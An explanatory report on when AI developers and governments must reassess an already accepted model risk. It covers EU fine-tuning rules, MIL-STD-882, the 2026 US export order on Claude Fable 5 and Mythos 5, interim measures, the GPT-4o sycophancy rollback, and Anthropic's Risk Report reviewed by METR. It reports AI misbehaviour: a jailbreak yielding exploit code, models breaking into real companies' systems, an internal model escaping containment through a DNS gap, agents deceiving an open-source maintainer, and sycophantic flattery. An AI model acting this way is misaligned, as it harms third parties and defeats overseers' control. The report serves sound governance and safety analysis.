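A developer could still adapt the defense ranks by tying them to the remaining safety margin. In the earlier example, the product team could approve changes up to a time horizon of 6 hours. The safety officer could then decide on horizons between 6 and 8 hours, and the board on those of 8 hours or more. A separate testing team would measure the horizon, so that nobody could avoid passing a decision up by reporting a shorter one.

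### The EU's one-third rule

Many changes to a model happen outside the company that made it. The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute.

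If a model's original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that trains the model further with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a provider, but one that uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ does not. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that compute is only an indicator of whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines also contain substitute thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate how much compute the original training used.

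The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by keeping its updates small.

The threshold for becoming a provider is far above the usual cost of fine-tuning. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, someone modifying GPT-4 would reach it only after spending almost $17 million on compute, while typical fine-tuning would cost less than $500,000.

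Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that compute is a poor measure of risk. Even a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes substantially and unexpectedly, and a small amount of malicious data can poison a model. System prompts, filters and connected document collections need no training compute, so no compute threshold can cover them.

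Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty to evaluate the resulting bot's systemic risks. The original developer has no such duty either, because it didn't do the fine-tuning.

One paper considers requiring every modifier to prove that the risk has not increased, but argues that this would burden companies that lack the staff or skills to run the tests. It instead proposes keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a short structured check of what could go wrong. If the scan reveals a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally leave the modifier's status unchanged, while connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would probably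 make the modifier a provider.

The proposal addresses cheap but dangerous changes, and Hacker and Holweg accept the high threshold only in combination with the scan. Its weakness is that modifiers would scan their own work, even though finding a major risk would bring them expensive duties. Hacker and Holweg write that firms "will – and should" arrange their role to avoid provider status. A regulator would need to check a sample of the scans, particularly those where the modifier found nothing.

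Hacker and Holweg were responding to the Commission's consultation draft, and the final guidelines kept the one-third figure. The Commission wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without heavy paperwork, and a clear number helps. But as a trigger for re-accepting risk, the threshold would miss nearly every change that matters.

The threshold can also miss large changes that several companies make in turn. Suppose one company adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the model in the example, and a second company adds the same amount to the result. Together they have added half the original compute, but neither has passed the threshold. The draft contained a partial safeguard, which made a modifier a provider if its training took the combined total past 10²⁵ operations. That would not help here, because the original model was already above that figure.

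Even above the threshold, the Commission limits the modifier's obligations to documenting the changes and the new training data. This record is useful as part of a baseline, but if the modifier does nothing more, nobody has accepted the risk of the modified model as a whole.

### A scaffold built by a customer

A company that builds a product around someone else's model becomes the provider of an AI system but not of the model. Hacker and Holweg explain that the Act's duties to assess systemic risk apply only to model providers. Such a company's duties are mostly limited to transparency and staff training, unless the product has a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Screening job applicants with a general chatbot is a high-risk use, but building an agent to find software flaws probably is not. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modestly fine-tunes the model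 is also only a system provider.

MIL-STD-882 is clearer because it assigns acceptance of the risk to the buyer. If the army buys a language model and connects it to valves, the contractor helps to rate the hazard and a government official accepts the risk. This makes sense because the army knows what the valves control and who works next to them. A civilian company that connects a model to its own machinery is in the same position and should likewise decide whether to accept the risk.

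Hacker and Holweg suggest that the developer test the base model in general conditions and the customer test the adapted model in the setting where it will operate. They also suggest that the developer keep a copy of the unmodified model. If something goes wrong, investigators can run the same request on that copy to see whether the fault was already there.

Hacker and Holweg give an example in which a model helps to maintain heavy machinery but draws on outdated manuals, and workers get hurt. The model worked as intended, but the company that built the system chose the wrong documents. Hacker and Holweg would hold that company liable for the injuries but not treat it as a model provider. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but courts apply it after the harm, whereas someone has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it.

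The division of labour works for customers who want their systems to be safe, but a criminal who builds a scaffold for attacking hospitals won't assess its risk to other people. For deliberate misuse, the original developer is usually the only company in the chain both able and willing to decide whether to accept the changed risk, so its acceptance has to cover the scaffolds that hostile users will build.

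### A modified open-weight model

Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer has to consider how other people might modify it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer who releases such a model's parameters must still assess that risk.

The developer can reassess the risk after release, but refusing to accept it again would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The decision would still affect the versions the developer hosts and the models it plans to release next.

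Anyone who fine-tunes the model and publishes the result makes a separate release decision. That person knows what the new training data contained and can choose not to publish. But if the training stayed below the one-third threshold, the guidelines do not give that person the duties of a model provider. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, describes this as a mismatch between legal responsibility and actual control, and argues that fine-tuning changes what a model can do and is more than an ordinary use of it.

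For open-weight models, it would be better to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. The original developer would be responsible for dangers it could reasonably have found by fine-tuning the model before release, and anyone who modifies the model would be responsible for dangers their own data or methods added. Some cases would remain disputed, because modification often draws out an ability that the original training had already produced.

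### The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government took over a decision about a released model from its developer. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

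On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

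Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). President Donald Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

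The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied inside the United States too, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

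The restrictions ended in two stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of either model no longer needed a licence, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. According to DW, Lutnick's letter listed conditions that Anthropic had accepted, including a promise to look for security risks proactively.

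### Whether the reasons justified the order

Nobody changed the model between 9 and 12 June. The decision was reopened because of new knowledge about the model's safeguards, which would also be grounds for reopening it under MIL-STD-882. Whether that knowledge was serious enough is disputed.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

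Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

The public evidence suggests that the bypass was minor, but Anthropic supplied most of that evidence, including the report that Moussouris reviewed, and the government gave no details of its concern in its order. A minor bypass can also be a fair reason to look for worse ones, but that reason would have supported a short investigation better than an immediate shutdown.

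Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the 18 days may have changed what the government knew about the safeguards more than they changed the risk.

### A decision above the developer

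The government had never formally accepted the risk of Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed officials about the release several times and they had not objected. Their silence left them with no agreed conditions against which to judge Amazon's report. Lutnick's later statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, sounds much more like an acceptance, because he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

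Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. The order barred foreign engineers at Anthropic from using the model to help fix the jailbreak, but it did not bar an American criminal from using the jailbreak. It stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic had to block access for everyone.

The order in which access returned made more sense. Mythos 5 came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time. Restoring access to Fable 5 depended on whether its safeguards would hold up under public use.

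A defense official who refuses a risk uses published risk levels and a written assessment. In June 2026, no agreed measure of jailbreak severity existed. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes users beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attack still needs and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things.

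Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. An administration official described a less formal process to Axios, in which any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

In such a regime, higher capability changes who decides, as in defense programmes. But "Mythos level" is a comparison with one product and has no published numerical threshold. It is also unclear what would happen if an older model reached that level through a better scaffold, since its developer would have no new release to submit.

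## What to do with the model until the decision is made

Testing a changed model and getting a decision from the right official can take weeks, and people keep using the model in the meantime. MIL-STD-882 requires an official to accept a risk before people are exposed to it, but soldiers were already driving the army truck when engineers learned that its brake fires were more common than they had thought. The standard sets no deadline for the new decision and has no rule on whether soldiers must stop driving the truck until then.

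A strict reader could infer that the fleet must be grounded, because every further journey exposes soldiers to a risk that nobody has accepted. But military users generally resist grounding a fleet, as Gill noted, so the official will probably be pressured to sign quickly.

The military services have their own ways to stop equipment from being used. The Air Force, for example, issues time compliance technical orders, which tell units to inspect or modify equipment by a set date. The most urgent kind takes the equipment out of service until the unit has done the work. These orders limit how long a unit can run a faulty part, but they deal with the repair. Engineers may discover a risk before they have a repair, and someone still has to decide whether the equipment may run in the meantime.

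The EU's Code of Practice goes further than MIL-STD-882. A signatory that finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. But that duty begins with the finding, and the difficult weeks are the ones before it, when the developer has a worrying test result but hasn't yet concluded whether the risk is acceptable.

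### Five interim measures

A developer that hosts its own model has more options than an army with a fleet of trucks, because the developer can change every user's access within hours.

| Measure | Main cost | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running and monitor it more closely | Computing power, staff time and some of the users' privacy | The risk is only a little above the accepted level, and staff can step in before a misuse does much damage |
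| Narrow access or tools | Lost work for the customers shut out, and time spent vetting the rest | The danger comes from a few tools or from users the developer doesn't know |
| Tighten safeguards | More refusals of harmless requests | The developer knows which technique or subject to block |
| Return to the earlier version | The update's improvements, and some disruption to customers' products | An update caused the problem, and the earlier version is still acceptable |
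| Withdraw the model | All of its benefits, including those to people who use it for defence | The possible harm is catastrophic, and nothing milder would work in time |

Monitoring the model until the decision is made adds to the cost of running it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's internal training and testing at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If a company spent $10 million a month on running a model and monitored customers' traffic as closely, it would pay about $2 million a month more. Monitoring also prevents harm only if someone reacts in time. The company has hours to cut off a long attack on a hospital's network, but a dangerous answer to a single question reaches the user before anyone reads the alert.

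It is easier to start with narrow access than to impose it later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. This plan took no existing access away from anyone outside the group. Narrowing access to a public model breaks products that other companies have built on it, so the developer will want stronger evidence before acting. Removing one tool or restoring a lower token limit often does less damage than removing users.

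The measures work best in combination. Suppose a hosted model's new hacking ability leads to one serious break-in every two weeks, and the review will take six weeks. The developer should expect three break-ins if it changes nothing, or two if it adds monitoring that stops a third of them. Restricting the model to vetted customers would stop 90% but takes a week to arrange, so the developer should expect 0.5 break-ins in the first week and 0.25 over the next five, for a total of 0.75. If it withdraws the model for that first week and then reopens it to vetted customers, it should expect only 0.25, and the outage lasts one week instead of the full six.

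OpenAI did something similar internally in July 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. A broad stop is easy to order because nobody has to work out first which workloads are dangerous.

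### A time limit for temporary measures

If an interim measure has no end date, a model can run for a year under "temporary" monitoring without anyone accepting its risk. The record of the measure should therefore include the date by which the authority will decide and what happens if it misses that date. The safest default is for the next stricter measure to take effect.

OpenAI's new alert procedure works this way on a much shorter timescale. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. MIL-STD-882 has no such default for a fielded system, so the system keeps running while officials are undecided.

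Imposing a restriction should also take less authority than lifting one. An engineer on night duty can't weigh the risk of a model for the whole company but can judge that an alert looks serious. If that engineer is wrong, customers lose a few hours of normal service. A developer could let any safety lead impose the first three measures in the table but leave the decision to restore normal service to the risk acceptance authority.

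### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented reversal of a model update is OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company described it in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

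OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the tests that counted towards launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

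The release and reversal took place over a few days:

1. **Friday 25 April.** The update finished rolling out, and OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend.
2. **Sunday 27 April.** Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour.
3. **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

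The faulty version ran for about two and a half days before OpenAI made any correction, and it was gone after about four days. The prompt edit was an interim measure that reduced the harm while OpenAI prepared the full remedy.

Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even if the test scores were good. It also planned to run a trial phase with volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates publicly. The explicit approval is the closest of these to a risk acceptance, because it requires OpenAI to decide whether the model's behaviour is acceptable, rather than infer this from good scores as it did before.

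These rules would probably have helped, though less than they seem to. Testers who say that a model feels off have not identified a hazard, and a launch committee with good metrics can overrule them again. A stronger rule would require someone to find out what the testers noticed before the launch. In this case, a few days of pointed questions to the model might well have been enough, since ordinary users found the problem in a weekend.

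The reversal went smoothly because the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI hosted the model, had kept the previous version, and knew that the fault was less severe in that version. The problem was also conspicuous enough that users complained about it in public. Users would have made no such complaints if the model had instead become better at writing malware without their noticing.

### When going back does not work

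None of the five measures affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can still warn the people who would have to defend against the new ability, share what it knows about detecting misuse, and reconsider its next release.

Reverting to the old model also doesn't undo harm already caused. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, and restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. If a model had a dangerous capability, any data stolen, malware written or procedures explained with its help remain after it is withdrawn. While preparing the new decision, the developer should also search its logs for such cases. It can search only the logs it has kept, and it keeps none for customers with zero data retention.

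In the remaining case, users have learned to draw an ability out of an unchanged model. There is no earlier version to go back to, because the current version is the one the authority accepted. If the developer has also updated the model since acceptance, restoring the old parameters may help very little. In the earlier retest example, the updated model succeeded at 26% of dangerous tasks with the best methods now available, and the old model succeeded at 20%. A rollback would have reduced the success rate by less than a quarter, and the people in charge might have believed that they had solved the problem.

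The developer can reduce the risk by limiting the conditions that the technique needs. If the ability appears only in runs of more than 10 million tokens, the developer can cap runs at 5 million while it reviews the risk. If the technique depends on a tool, the developer can remove the tool. Both measures also block honest customers with long jobs, so the developer should make clear that they are temporary.

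### Whether there will be a warning

Everything so far depends on the developer learning of the higher risk in time to act. This is reasonable to assume for trucks, because although the first brake fires are terrible for the people in those trucks, the army learns from them about the danger to the rest of the fleet. Critics of applying such methods to AI object that the first clear sign of a sufficiently dangerous ability may be the disaster itself. Once a model has helped someone start a pandemic, or has permanently escaped its developer's control, it is too late to decide whether to re-accept its risk.

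Defenders of re-acceptance reply that test results can set off triggers long before any harm occurs, and that a safety margin leaves time to respond. This reply holds only if the margin leaves enough time to detect a capability gain, assess it, decide what to do and put a remedy in place.

Suppose the margin is one doubling of the model's time horizon, and the horizon doubles every 26 weeks. The developer tests every 13 weeks. A full assessment then takes three weeks, the decision takes one, and building a better filter takes four. In the worst case, the filter is ready after 21 weeks, five weeks before the model reaches the limit. If the horizon doubles every 17 weeks, the filter arrives four weeks too late. If it doubles every 13 weeks, the model reaches the limit on the day of the next test, so the test gives no advance warning.

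Progress may be speeding up in this way. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That estimate is about successive models, and a released model may improve more slowly. Even so, a margin that was large enough in 2025 may now be too small. The easiest way to recover time is to prepare interim measures in advance. A developer that can lower a token cap within an hour doesn't need to finish its new filter before the model reaches the limit.

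OpenAI used an early trigger for Astra, announcing stricter controls before it had concluded that the model had reached Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced the controls the next day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, reports that the company concluded Astra did meet the threshold, so acting on the weaker finding gained it more than three weeks.

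The objection is still partly right. A published scaffold can use up a whole margin in a day, whatever the average rate of progress. Models may also hide their capabilities during tests, and the means of stopping a model can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls before this happened. A shutdown should count as an available measure only if it has been tested.

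Re-acceptance cannot be the main protection against harms that nobody could survive or undo. For those, the original decision to accept the risk has to be sound enough that a late warning would not be fatal, which may mean withholding the model or even stopping its training. Re-acceptance is better suited to risks that grow in steps, with limited damage at each one, as most criminal hacking has so far.

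### Holding back the next model

A developer can also hold back models it hasn't released yet. This frees staff to deal with the model people are already using and avoids adding a second unexamined risk during the review, though it doesn't directly change the model in use. It can also slow the improvement that older models get when people fine-tune them on newer models' answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, and news reports have sometimes treated their separate measures as one. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats Anthropic's release pause and its six-week delay as a single measure, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes them in passages the article quotes. In the table, pretraining means a model's long initial training on large amounts of data, and reinforcement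 learning means later training that rewards good results.

| Measure | What the company held back | What continued | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Service for models already released | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's internal limit | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | While it strengthened monitoring and controls |
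| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and development | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| OpenAI's training pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Not specified | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's hold on a large run | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | No end date given on 18 August |
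| OpenAI's hold on Astra work | Astra activities below its new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Until each activity complied |

Anthropic's release pause, announced on 30 November, is the closest of these to a refusal to accept a risk. The company found that its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, fell short of what more capable models require, and made better classifiers the condition for release. It has published no measure of how good they must be, so outsiders cannot tell when it has met the condition. The pause doesn't affect existing products. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay doesn't affect them either.

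The training delay, by contrast, is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to Rojas.

OpenAI's measures in August followed the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, and none of them was a general halt. The company kept a planned large run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its safeguards, and it resumed Astra work in stages, starting with safety research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* gives the same account of the measures' scope. The company paused training of its most powerful models again after the escape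 in September. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* had described the stronger defences with which frontier training would resume.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026) thinks is slightly too low, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The two assessments are compatible. A company's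 other research continues during the pause, so it can lose six weeks against its competitors while the capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

The same forecast supports a less conspicuous measure, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. Even if the forecast is wrong, the waiting period allows time for testing before one of the riskiest uses of a new model, much as MIL-STD-882 requires a risk to be accepted before exposure to it.

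Outsiders can hardly check any of this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Public statements can't settle that, but evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with what the company calls employee-like access, and they could compare the delay with the earlier training schedule.

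## How Anthropic reassessed its models' risk in 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, about six months after the first. In the 186-page report, Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings and acknowledged that it was less confident in another. In November, METR, which had read the private version, concluded that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

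### The models and the ratings

The baseline is the February report, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model under review. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reassessed one newer model, Mythos Preview. The August report describes the situation on 15 July and mainly covers two even newer models. One is Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The other, "Model 2", is for internal use, and Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff were already using both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

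The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz compares two of Anthropic's figures. On the company's general index of capability, Model 2 gained only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer that watched only the general index would have missed most of the change that matters for automated research.

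*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, lists four dangers and reports that the ratings of two rose.

| Danger | Rating in August | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low, up from very low | Models broke into real systems during tests |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Raised, but no higher than low | A safeguard had not covered some conversations |
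| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Not raised | Anthropic had reworded this threshold in May |
| Automated research | Low, with less confidence | The most concrete tests no longer registered improvements |

The blog post describes the rating for automated research as unchanged. But METR (2026), which reviewed the February report in May, criticised a rating of "very low" as inadequately supported. If "very low" was the February rating for automated research, then that rating also rose.

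The misalignment rating rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. By Mowshowitz's account, the claims together pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Raising a rating because the evidence has weakened is sound practice.

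SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the higher rating applied to "smaller hazards". That phrase can mislead readers, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines this category by sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

### Break-ins during hacking tests

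On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real companies during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic analysed these cases and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of hidden plans, but the August report mostly analyses hidden plans, such as a model quietly undermining safety research. Mowshowitz objects that this focus on intentional harm leaves out damage a model does while pursuing another goal.

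The finding about concealment does not cover a separate case that AISI revealed on 4 August, in which agents based on Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations during a test. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office, one agent used deception to pressure a maintainer of an open-source software project. This behaviour is closer to the dangers in the August report than recklessness is.

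Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic found the three break-ins only later, in a large review of old test runs prompted by events at OpenAI. Under MIL-STD-882, those events would count as experience with similar systems, and they show why the standard lists such experience as a source. The review came late, as one incident from April had gone undetected for about three months.

The review covered 141,006 runs, so three break-ins is a rate of about one in 47,000 runs. That per-run rate is Remote in the example bands of MIL-STD-882. But if the rate stayed the same, another 141,006 runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one break-in. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and months the runs covered. Without those details, outsiders can't work out a yearly rate or tell whether newer models are worse.

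The incidents became public two weeks after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. Anthropic considered them anyway, which its policy allows but does not require. It still rated the risk "low" before publishing its full analysis in September, so the next report should revisit the rating in light of that analysis.

All three grounds for reopening a decision applied. The incidents were new knowledge, and Anthropic cited them as its reason for the higher rating. Mythos 5 and Model 2 were new designs, and staff were giving them a lot of work inside the company, which was a new use. The new designs and new use would have required a fresh decision even if every test had been properly isolated from the internet.

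### Eleven months without a filter

The change to the weapons rating is a simpler case of new knowledge. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons and first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

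Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated this risk in February, so the rating was wrong even though the system had not changed since. Anthropic was right to revise the rating retroactively, because the risk had been higher throughout the period. The gap was probably less dangerous than the number of conversations suggests, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier to trace.

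Gill's rule that only verified safeguards lower the assessed risk would have helped. Under that rule, February's rating could not have counted the filter until someone had checked every route people used to reach the models.

### METR's two documents

Automated research is a danger because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. According to the public report in August, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two times.

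METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

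METR's wording is better because nobody can measure research speed accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic also left itself no safety margin by treating the threshold as not crossed when its best estimate was just below it. By contrast, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level.

METR's second document that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes from the same investigation, for which Anthropic shared the private report and extensive internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training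 compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

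| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

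The published numbers alone are not enough to establish that progress has doubled. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it in full might not settle the question.

### What the threshold requires

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic counts the threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of AI progress, and automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

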